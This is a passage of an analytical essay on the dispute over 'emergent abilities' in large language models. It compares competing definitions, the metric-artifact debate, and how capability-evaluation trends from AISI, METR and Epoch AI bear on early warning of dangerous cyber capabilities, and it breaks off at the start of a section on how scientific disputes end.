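Berti and colleagues ask in their survey whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks emergent under a pass-or-fail metric but improves continuously under a finer one. No experiment can answer this until people agree on what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2022 that emergence can reasonably be interpreted in many ways, and chose one definition. It is still used, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models*, but there are now several competing definitions.

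In the 2022 sense, the evidence for an emergent ability is a score that rises both sharply and unpredictably as models grow. To show both, researchers would need to test models that are close together in size, and to have seriously tried and failed to predict the scores.

In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. One of their reasons was that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite taking less compute to train. They also wanted the definition to cover turning points during a single training run. As evidence of emergence, they look for a score that stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below some value, preferably under continuous metrics too.

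The older examples can still qualify, because loss falls as models grow. But the definition is no longer specific to large models, since a small model can reach the same loss by training for longer. Linzen's objection also applies, because an untrained network has a high loss and no abilities. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training setup. Du and colleagues compared models that shared the same training data, tokenizer and architecture, and a different mixture of text would give different losses.

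*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes its definition of emergence from the study of complex systems. Physicists can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. Under the paper's definition, emergence requires at least a shorter description of this kind that still predicts what the system will do. The change does not have to be abrupt. A language model would have an emergent ability if it succeeded at a task because its network had formed a compact mechanism, and if researchers could explain its behaviour through that mechanism without referring to individual weights.

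Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- a new internal organisation appears as the system gains components;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organisation that allows a new description;
- the model uses compressed internal representations;
- it discovers new basic elements from which it can encode regularities;
- it can apply what it learned on one task to others.

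Scores alone can't show this. A better candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in size. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about this example, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

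They exclude some jumps that other writers would call emergent. If a network gradually assembled an internal program that worked only once the last part was in place, its score would rise suddenly, but they say this wouldn't make the ability emergent. Barak's multi-step tasks and the quanta hypothesis both describe something close to this case.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also appeals to complex systems but reaches the opposite conclusion. Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. A network that learns to recognise cats stores this ability across its weights, and no single neuron or layer has it. He therefore regards the ability as a property of the whole system and as genuinely emergent.

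This makes "emergent" apply to nearly everything a neural network learns, including skills that improve steadily. That may be a reasonable way to describe neural networks, but it can't explain why three-digit addition has a different curve from another task. Havlík does cite a finding relevant to the jumps, which is that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion can affect a network as much as replacing all of them. This fits the evidence that luck can decide whether a model learns a task.

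Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that emergent tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that developers don't explicitly include them in training. Krakauer and colleagues found that other studies define emergence by this alone, and apply the term to numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. Evidence for this kind of emergence would come from the training data and procedure, regardless of the shape of the scaling curve.

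It is hard to decide what counts as explicit training. If the developer's only instruction is to predict the next token, translation and addition both count as emergent. If the training text contains thousands of worked sums, one could equally say the model was trained on addition. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language data may implicitly "program" a model to do many such tasks. An ability could also stop counting as emergent once a developer added exercises for it, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

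### What remains without the word

Because "emergent" has so many meanings, some of the disagreement may be only about language. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), beginning with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people separate these meanings, they no longer disagree.

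Chalmers recommends barring the disputed word and its synonyms, then asking the parties to state their disagreement without them. If they can find a factual disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. Otherwise it probably was, except in rare cases where the word expresses something so basic that the language has no other way to put it. The parties may have to repeat this if their new statement contains another ambiguous word. The result depends on who is arguing, because two pairs of people can argue over the same sentence for different reasons.

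The table compares how several definitions of "emergent" classify the same three cases: GPT-3's multi-digit addition, the IPA transliteration task on which LaMDA's loss has a kink, and the small counting models, where performance jumped with size under one random seed but followed an almost straight line under another.

| Definition of "emergent" | Multi-digit addition | Kink in the loss | Jump with one seed only |
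|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and unpredictable with size | Yes by exact match, no by edit distance | Yes by score, but the loss only changes slope | Yes for that seed, but not necessarily for the average |
| Absent at higher training loss, present at lower | Yes by exact match | Probably, but this needs a plot against training loss | No, if both runs have the same training loss |
| New compact internal mechanism | Unknown without examining the network | Unknown, although the kink is a hint | Possible, and researchers could compare the two networks |
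| Not explicitly trained for | Yes for GPT-3, no for a model drilled on sums | Yes, if next-token prediction is the only training | No for counting, arguable for longer sequences |

Wei and Schaeffer agree on the measurements in the second column. Both accept that GPT-3's exact-match score rises steeply with size and that its edit distance improves more gradually. Without the words "emergent" and "mirage", their argument over GPT-3's addition is only about which metric to use, and that depends on the purpose. Exact match suits a user who needs correct sums, but a developer studying how the model improves also needs a finer metric.

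The dispute between Krakauer and colleagues and the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues is also largely about the meaning of "emergent". Wei and colleagues described scores and did not claim that the network had formed a compact mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for such mechanisms, but they don't deny that the scores rose. Their disagreement with Havlík is about more than the word, because whether a given network contains a simple mechanism that explains its behaviour is a factual question about the network.

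The two sides still disagree about prediction when the word "emergent" is removed, but they also used "predictable" differently. Wei meant that extending the flat part of a score curve wouldn't reveal the later rise, and that he knew of no smoother measure that would. Koyejo meant that progress looks regular under a suitable metric. The factual question is whether someone who has only the smaller models can state the larger model's exact-match score in advance, and with what error. The answer varies by task and method.

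In the forum discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter said that exact match and accuracy were natural metrics, which people had chosen before anyone saw the results, while the critics had picked edit distance afterwards to make the jumps go away. Another replied that giving partial credit is just as natural, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look smooth if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score. A third pointed out that one can always redraw a rising curve as a straight line once all the points are known, which is different from predicting the next point. The second commenter's forecast is useful because later results could prove it wrong.

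Several other questions remain factual:

- How many of the reported jumps disappear under a continuous metric?
- Does the loss on any task bend or jump at a particular model size?
- Does the same jump appear when researchers repeat the training with other seeds?
- Does anything inside the network reorganise when the score rises?

These questions can all be asked without the word "emergent", and each needs a different experiment. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. That would be reasonable for the argument about what to call GPT-3's addition, but not for these questions.

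Chalmers also warns that words sometimes matter because of their associations, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. "Emergent" suggests something surprising that developers don't control, and "mirage" suggests that there is nothing to see. Someone who reads only the headline is likely to pick up these associations, whichever definition the researchers intended.

### Whether the new definitions rescue a failed claim

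One could object that these redefinitions protect a claim that evidence had weakened. The 2022 version was striking because it combined large size, suddenness and surprise. Wei put less weight on suddenness after critics showed that scoring exaggerated some of the jumps, and Du and colleagues replaced size with loss after smaller models matched larger ones. If supporters can drop whichever part fails and keep the name, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

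The reply is that the old definition joined two properties, suddenness and unpredictability, that can occur separately. A commenter on the Stanford preprint illustrated this with two claims about computer hacking. The first is that models will suddenly be able to hack competently at 10²⁸ FLOPs of training, and the second is that they will suddenly be able to do so at some level nobody can predict. Both changes are sudden, but only the second is unpredictable. Evidence against suddenness therefore doesn't settle whether abilities are unpredictable, which has to be tested separately.

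The dates also suggest that emergence was not redefined to rescue it from the Stanford paper. In 2022, before that paper existed, Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure calculated from the loss. They suggested viewing emergence as a function of many correlated variables, and warned that differences in training data complicate comparisons between model families. Du and colleagues developed this approach into a definition and tested it on models they had trained for the purpose.

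The strength of the objection depends on whether a new definition comes with claims that could turn out false. Wei's claim about unpredictability could, and some of the later forecasts count against it. Du and colleagues' claim that models with the same loss have the same abilities could too. The experiments with random restarts already give some evidence against it, because models with similar training losses differed on exam questions, although those models were partly scrambled.

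Krakauer and colleagues can hardly be rescuing the 2022 claim, since their definition is stricter and they consider the evidence incomplete for every kind of emergence they review. The objection is strongest against the two broadest definitions, which call an ability emergent because nobody trained for it explicitly or because it belongs to the network as a whole. Almost any result on almost any task fits these definitions.

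## What the dispute means for warning of dangerous capabilities

Redefining "emergent" doesn't resolve the worry from 2022 that testers might find one model harmless and then discover a dangerous ability in the next. Both sides had moved towards the view that scoring produces some of the jumps, but not necessarily all of them, so whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can depend on what testers measure. To test for safety, they need a measure that gives enough warning.

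### Watching a smoother measure

If an ability improves smoothly under some measure, testers can track that measure and give warning before any model completes the whole task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, follows trends partly for this reason. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it tracks progress on cybersecurity tasks to help governments prepare.

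Harm often requires a model to finish a whole task, and partial progress doesn't show how close a model is to doing so. Suppose that three successive models get an average of 40%, 50% and 60% of the way through a dangerous task. The next model may be dangerous if models start to finish the task once they average 65%, but several more harmless models may come first if that happens only at 95%. The trend so far is equally smooth in either case, so it works as a warning only if testers chose the measure before the ability appeared and know how that measure relates to finishing the task.

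Researchers have sometimes forecast abilities from near-zero scores, but the best of these forecasts relied on worked solutions to the task. AISI accepts that its trends don't show when models will reach any particular level of capability.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

One of AISI's tests measures both partial progress and full success on the same attempts. The model must take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported AISI's results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

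| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed clearly more steps on average than an earlier model that already got halfway, and it was the first model to complete a whole attempt. Both descriptions of its progress are true, as they were for GPT-3's addition.

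Ten attempts are too few to measure well how often a model finishes. A model that finishes 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative here because failed attempts also count towards it.

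The results from May are less likely to be due to chance. A later saved version of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that notable jumps don't always require a new model release, so testing a model once, before its launch, may not be enough.

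### From steps to completions

Errors could compound over the 32 steps of this exercise as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step, whatever happened before, and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model with a 90% chance at each step would finish about 3% of attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.034), while one with a 96.3% chance would finish about 30%, which was Mythos Preview's rate in April.

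| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 96.3% | 18.2 | 30% |
| 97.5% | 21.7 | 44% |

If the exercise worked this way, testers would have a good early warning. They could calculate the chance of success at each step from the average number of steps completed, track that chance over time, and predict full completions while they were still rare.

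The real scores only loosely fit the assumption that every step has the same, independent chance of success. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a chance of about 95.3% at each step. At that rate it should have finished about 22% of its attempts, but it finished none. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so it should have finished about 46%, but it finished 30%. With so few attempts, chance could explain both gaps, but there are also good reasons to doubt that the steps are independent.

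Steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can block everything after it. If a model always completed the first 18 steps, had a 30% chance of completing the nineteenth, and, once past it, always completed the rest, it would average about 22 steps and finish 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April. Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Those seven could have stopped at widely different steps, so the average doesn't prove that there was one hard step. On the second exercise, however, AISI reported that the April version got stuck on particular sections.

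An obstacle like this would undermine the warning, because models could improve at everything else and still stop after 18 steps, then start finishing the task as soon as one could pass the nineteenth. Testers would do better to measure how close models come to passing the hard step, but they would first have to know which step it was.

Failures can also be linked when a wrong assumption early in an attempt spoils many later steps, though a model that notices its mistake can go back and try something else. An attempt may also end because the model runs out of tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that three of five models were still making progress on the exercise near that limit.

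On other tests, the gain from a larger token budget varied widely. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what newer models can do. Testers who see a smooth curve at a low budget can therefore miss an ability that needs more tokens.

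### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The research organisation METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a skilled human would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR (2026) put this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on its original set of tasks. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the horizon for an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes.

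Both figures come from a single curve. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In the formula that METR (2026) gives for this curve,

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls with task length. For Opus 4.5, β is about 0.58. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, it is about 1.0.

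Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore picks out shorter tasks on the same model's curve. It can't show a jump, meaning a sudden change between one model and the next. If every model's curve had the same steepness, both horizons would grow at the same rate, and the 80% horizon would reach any given length later. METR's early data came close to this, with the two horizons doubling every 212 and 213 days (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*). If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, it lags by two doublings, or about 14 months.

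Opus 4.5 departed from this pattern. Its 50% horizon was nearly five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. A tester who followed only the 50% horizon would therefore have reported much faster progress than one who followed only the 80% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a third standard, the reliability of humans on the same tasks, and finds a much steeper trend than with a fixed 50%.

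The shape of the fitted curve also contributes to the gap. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

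Time horizon estimates are so uncertain that only large differences between models stand out. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% to 320 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the tasks changed.

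A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task of that length could be one that the model completes every time.

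Ord suggested that the curves could be explained by a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, which is close to assuming that steps are independent. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 80% horizon. But Ord had noted that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would flatten the curve even if the chance of failure stayed constant within each task.

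Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves alone can't rule out that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, but interpreting them requires further assumptions. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So neither a time horizon nor an average number of steps is enough to predict how often a model will finish a particular long task.

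The success rate a model needs depends on how it is used. METR says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Someone who can keep trying needs a much lower rate, so a model can become dangerous in their hands while its completion rate is still close to zero. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

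This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. That is true of AISI's 32-step exercise, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt could lead defenders to block the next one. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### How people described the models of 2026

AISI doesn't use the word "emergent" in these two posts on Mythos Preview. In April it called the model a "step up". In May it compared the model with the trend over time in earlier models, whereas the 2022 comparison was between models of different sizes. A model can be ahead of the trend without having any ability that earlier models lacked.

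AISI's trend was a test of the early-warning argument. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the 80% time horizon on its narrower cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI left open whether this was an "isolated break" or the start of a faster trend. Anyone following the measure would have known the ability was growing quickly, but would have expected these results later.

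The measure also reached its limit just as models became more capable. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described an upward bend in its capability trend. It combined many benchmarks into a single index, which rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after a chosen date as before it, depending on the date. The choice of benchmarks also affected the result, and few of them were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic introduced the index with Mythos Preview, so nobody had been using it as a warning beforehand.

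Anthropic was concerned about whether AI was speeding up the development of further AI. It attributed the bend in the index to human research instead, and noted that the index couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would contribute to later models. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, mainly because staff who used it every day didn't find it close to replacing senior researchers. The smooth index was therefore only part of the evidence, and Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

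Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 was the less capable model, so its lower position doesn't show that progress had slowed.

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview was a major leap. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that its scores on AISI's easier tests of single skills were similar to other leading models' scores. *How good is Mythos?* says some results are compatible with the model being either exactly on trend or several months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* accepts that there was a jump but suggests it might be temporary if Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power. It also considers whether Anthropic's own benchmarks exaggerated the gain.

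In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On many of the tests that had made the two models look equal, both scored close to the maximum. Some comparisons had also used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

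These results mostly concern the ability to exploit known weaknesses in software. The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to finding new ones. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more new weaknesses than before, but they may also have spent much more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor finding and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding new weaknesses.

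The concern about dangerous capabilities applies even if abilities develop gradually, because they can still arrive earlier than expected. Suppose a company needs a year to secure its systems and uses the old trend to decide when to start. If a model with the relevant ability arrives seven months early, the company has only five months to prepare, even if progress looks smooth again once testers add the new model to the graph.

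## How surveys, textbooks and official reports now describe the question

By 2026, many people were learning about emergent abilities from surveys, textbooks, lectures and magazine articles rather than from the papers that started the dispute. If researchers now share one view of the dispute, these summaries should reflect it. Their writers can treat the sudden jumps in performance as real, treat them as artifacts of scoring, say that the answer depends on the metric, or leave the matter open.

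### Eight summaries from 2024 to 2026

Eight texts give a rough picture. Quanta Magazine (2024) covered the Stanford work for general readers. *Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models*, from the same year, is an opinion piece on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine. Anna Rogers, who studies language models at the IT University of Copenhagen, examined five common claims about them with Luccioni in *Position* (2023). The final version appeared at a conference in 2024. Rogers returned to the claim about emergence in a set of lecture slides, *Facts on LLMs* (2025).

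The other four are the paper by Krakauer and colleagues, the survey by Berti and colleagues, Zhao's monograph on deep-learning theory, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course.

| Text | Date | Description of the jumps | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications of the ACM | 2024 | Language models have no emergent properties, and the supposed critical size means little | Artifact |
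| Quanta Magazine | February 2024 | The jump in addition vanishes under another metric, but this doesn't fully dispel emergence | Depends on the metric |
| Rogers and Luccioni | 2024 | Emergence is one of five common claims that need many caveats | Open |
| Krakauer and colleagues | June 2025 | A jump in scores can't establish emergence without evidence of a compact internal mechanism | None of the four |
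| Rogers | September 2025 | The sharpness comes from metrics that aren't continuous | Artifact |
| Berti and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | Some jumps disappear under continuous metrics, others persist, and the debate continues | Open |
| Zhao | July 2026 | Metrics and mixtures of easy and hard questions can create apparent jumps | Depends on the metric |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | October 2026 | Abilities appear suddenly with size, but critics contest the suddenness | Open |

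None of the eight, taken as a whole, treats the jumps simply as real. Two call them artifacts, and five either leave the matter open or say the answer depends on the metric. Those last two positions are hard to separate. Berti and colleagues could go in either group, because they say the debate continues but also report that changing the metric removes some jumps and not others.

The count shows that cautious wording is common, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all writers use it, because these texts aren't a random sample and Rogers contributed to two of them. The texts that call the question open also draw on very different amounts of evidence. Berti and colleagues leave it open after reviewing several years of conflicting experiments, whereas the textbook presents only one paper on each side.

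### Several positions in one survey

The survey by Berti and colleagues is the most thorough of the eight, but readers could quote it for either the original claim or the doubt about it. They open their main section in the language of 2022, saying that emergent abilities are "not a product of gradual improvement" and appear abruptly at a certain scale. They call GPT-3's rise on three-digit addition sudden, although there was no model between the two largest sizes. Shortly afterwards they ask whether emergent abilities exist at all, and describe a continuing debate.

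They prefer to stop relying on score curves, because they argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They adopt a standard based on the one proposed by Krakauer and colleagues. Under it, researchers would check whether a simple circuit inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. For addition, researchers might find where a network represents a carried 1, alter it, and see whether the next digit of the answer changes as expected.

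Berti and colleagues say that interpretability research, which studies the inside of networks, has begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested. But this standard concerns a different question from the one in dispute in 2023. Finding a clear circuit for carrying in a network, for example, wouldn't show whether its score had improved gradually as it grew or jumped in a way that nobody forecast.

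The survey drew its papers from a Google Scholar search for the phrases "Emergent Abilities" and "Large Language model", and from following citations from the founding papers. It favoured studies that added some insight over those that only reported a new jump. Such a search is less likely to find work by researchers who still study sudden improvements but have stopped calling them emergent, so the survey describes a literature in which people still use the word.

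Within that literature, the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues remains the starting point. Berti and colleagues call its definition the most used in academic work. Their support is thin, since they cite three papers and one of them, by Ganguli and colleagues, came out four months before the definition. But Krakauer and colleagues, who reject the definition, also begin their account of the field by quoting it.

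### What students learn

*Agentic Large Language Models* follows the same order. Its chapter on scaling first teaches students that loss falls smoothly and predictably with compute, data and parameters, then introduces emergent abilities as one of four phenomena that test the limits of this pattern. The first paragraph on emergent abilities presents the 2022 claim with the eight graphs from Wei and colleagues' paper. The second gives Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that the metric may cause the jumps, with their graphs of GPT-3's arithmetic.

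Students who take the course in late 2026 learn the dispute roughly as it stood in 2023. The course doesn't cover the jumps that researchers later found under continuous metrics, or the attempts to forecast scores from small models.

The textbook also oversimplifies the scoring argument. It attributes the sharp jumps in accuracy and exact match to the fact that these metrics are not smooth, but a score averaged over a whole test jumps only if many questions become solvable within a narrow range of model sizes.

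The textbook gives students little practice in applying the warning. Its next topic is inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In one task, the model sees examples of bets in which the sensible ones always won and the foolish ones always lost, and then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds. According to the textbook, models start near chance on such tasks and fall below it at around 10²² FLOPs of training. This is another threshold in a score, but the textbook doesn't discuss whether a smoother metric would show the decline starting earlier.

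Zhao gives the metric more prominence. His chapter on emergence covers metrics and apparent jumps before mathematical models of how abilities might emerge. Someone reading in order will therefore consider whether the scoring could have produced a curve before looking for a mechanism behind it. But his book is for researchers and mathematically trained readers, so it will probably reach fewer people than an introductory course.

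In her 2025 lecture, Rogers took the hardest line of the three. She went through four definitions of emergence and found fault with each:

- If "emergent" means absent in small models and present in large ones, she replied that this is to be expected when the training data contain material similar to the test.
- If it means that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably, she told students that Schaeffer and colleagues had shown the sharpness to be an artifact.
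- If it means that the model learned something from its training data, she asked why people don't just say "machine learning".
- If it means that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability, she said that researchers can't show this without analysing the training data.

Her second answer claims more than the evidence supports. Schaeffer and colleagues had made that claim about only some of the reported abilities, and other researchers had since found sudden changes that remain under continuous metrics. Her first answer is fairer, but it explains the rise without denying that it happened. If larger models are better at using rare material in the training data, their scores could still rise abruptly.

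Rogers also directed students to a third explanation, besides real jumps and scoring artifacts. Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that nearly all the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memorised knowledge of Hinduism and one on the grammar of nonsense words.

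Berti and colleagues question whether Lu and colleagues' explanation still holds, because newer models score far higher on mathematics, programming and science tests. High scores alone don't show where the ability comes from, which is what Lu and colleagues were asking. To test their explanation, someone would have to measure how newer models perform without examples or training in following instructions. Even if Lu and colleagues are right, the question remains whether the ability to learn from examples itself appears gradually or suddenly as models grow.

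### Explanations for policymakers

The word "emergent" already had a meaning in other sciences, which creates an extra difficulty for people outside research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in an explainer that journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress have discussed emergent capabilities, often without a clear idea of what the term means or implies.

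The explainer distinguishes the sense of "emergence" now common for language models from the older sense used in the study of complex systems. Deep learning always involves emergence in the older sense, because it is hard to predict a network's behavior from its millions or billions of parameters.

This distinction matters in a hearing or a policy paper. If an expert testifies that all neural networks have emergent properties, a legislator could take it as a warning that dangerous abilities will appear without notice. But the expert's claim is about how hard networks are to explain, and it would be true even if every test score rose in a straight line with scale.

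Government testers can report their results without using the word "emergence", as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its posts on Claude Mythos Preview. Policymakers can then act on the institute's figures without first deciding what counts as emergence.

### Polls of researchers

The statements that writers repeat in published summaries may differ from what most researchers think. Rogers published the most relevant poll in 2024, with answers from 220 researchers and PhD students in natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The main results she presents in her lecture are that most respondents took "emergence" to mean roughly the same as generalisation, and that most didn't believe in emergence.

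The second result probably concerns a different question from the one the Stanford critics raised, although it appears to support them. In July 2024, Rogers wrote on the social network Bluesky that NLP papers use "emergent properties" in at least four senses. The most common one in her polls was properties "not backed by training data". She added that this sense gets the most headlines and has the least evidence.

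Someone can reject emergence in this sense and still think that the jumps are real. GPT-3's training data included plenty of arithmetic, so its ability to add has support in the data, however steeply its score rose. Another researcher might believe that models can do things very unlike anything in their training data, but that they acquire those abilities gradually. The poll therefore gives little information about how many researchers accept the scoring argument.

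Respondents probably took emergence to mean a strong form of generalisation, in which a model succeeds at something its training data did nothing to prepare it for. If they had meant generalisation of any kind, the two results together would imply that most of them think language models cannot generalise at all, which seems unlikely for people who work with them.

Even if the 220 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so roughly 57% would have to agree to infer a majority in the field. In a separate survey of 303 researchers, Rogers and her colleagues found that students were less sceptical than senior researchers about whether systems based on language models can count as intelligent. If opinions on emergence differ in the same way, the result also depends partly on how many PhD students took part.

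That survey also suggests why the word provokes strong reactions. Respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence. A researcher who equates emergence with generalisation may therefore take a question about emergent abilities as one about whether the model is intelligent, which is unrelated to the shape of a scaling curve.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (2023) reports a broader poll, but it can't fill the gap because it dates from May and June 2022, a year before the Stanford paper. Respondents split evenly on whether language models understand language. They also had to predict how others would answer, and the results showed false beliefs about what their colleagues thought. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that most researchers now regard emergence as real, or as a mirage.

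A better poll would leave out the word "emergent". Respondents could instead look at a few of the disputed curves and say whether each jump would remain under a continuous metric and whether anyone could have forecast it from smaller models. Researchers who disagree about what the word means could still give comparable answers.

### Citing both papers and changing the experiments

Many writers now cite the 2022 and 2023 papers together. They may be summarizing the evidence or just following a habit, and what they write next shows which. The textbook includes the warning about metrics but does not apply it when teaching students about the next threshold. Rogers gives a more extreme example of habit, quoting a paper whose researchers advise against using language models directly for one kind of text analysis but believe that the models' "emergence capabilities" hold promise for it. The phrase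 makes no testable claim about size, sharpness or metrics.

The evidence of change is better among researchers who study the jumps themselves. Berti and colleagues describe three studies that checked their results under continuous metrics: one on training loss by Du and colleagues, one on data mixtures by Gu and colleagues, and one on random seeds by Zhao, Qin and colleagues. Each group reported a sudden change and expected readers to ask whether the metric had caused it.

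The scoring argument puts the burden of proof mainly on people who claim that an ability appeared suddenly. Sun and Wang reported gradual change in their study of leaderboard models, so they had less need for a second metric.

Three studies of emergence can't show whether researchers in general now report a continuous metric alongside a sudden improvement, because anyone writing about the dispute has a special reason to do so. The practice also wasn't new. The BIG-Bench team and Wei and colleagues both compared scores with a smoother measure in 2022, although Wei and colleagues treated the comparison as a side question, while the later studies made it one of their main tests. To find out whether the practice has spread, someone would have to count how many papers reporting a sudden improvement also give a continuous metric, before and after 2023.

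## Ways a scientific dispute can end, and which one fits

Writers may adopt the same cautious wording because the evidence persuaded them, because they tired of the argument, or because they want a phrase that nobody will object to. Philosophers and sociologists have classified the ways scientific disputes end, and each kind of ending should leave different traces in what researchers publish.

### When a dispute counts as closed

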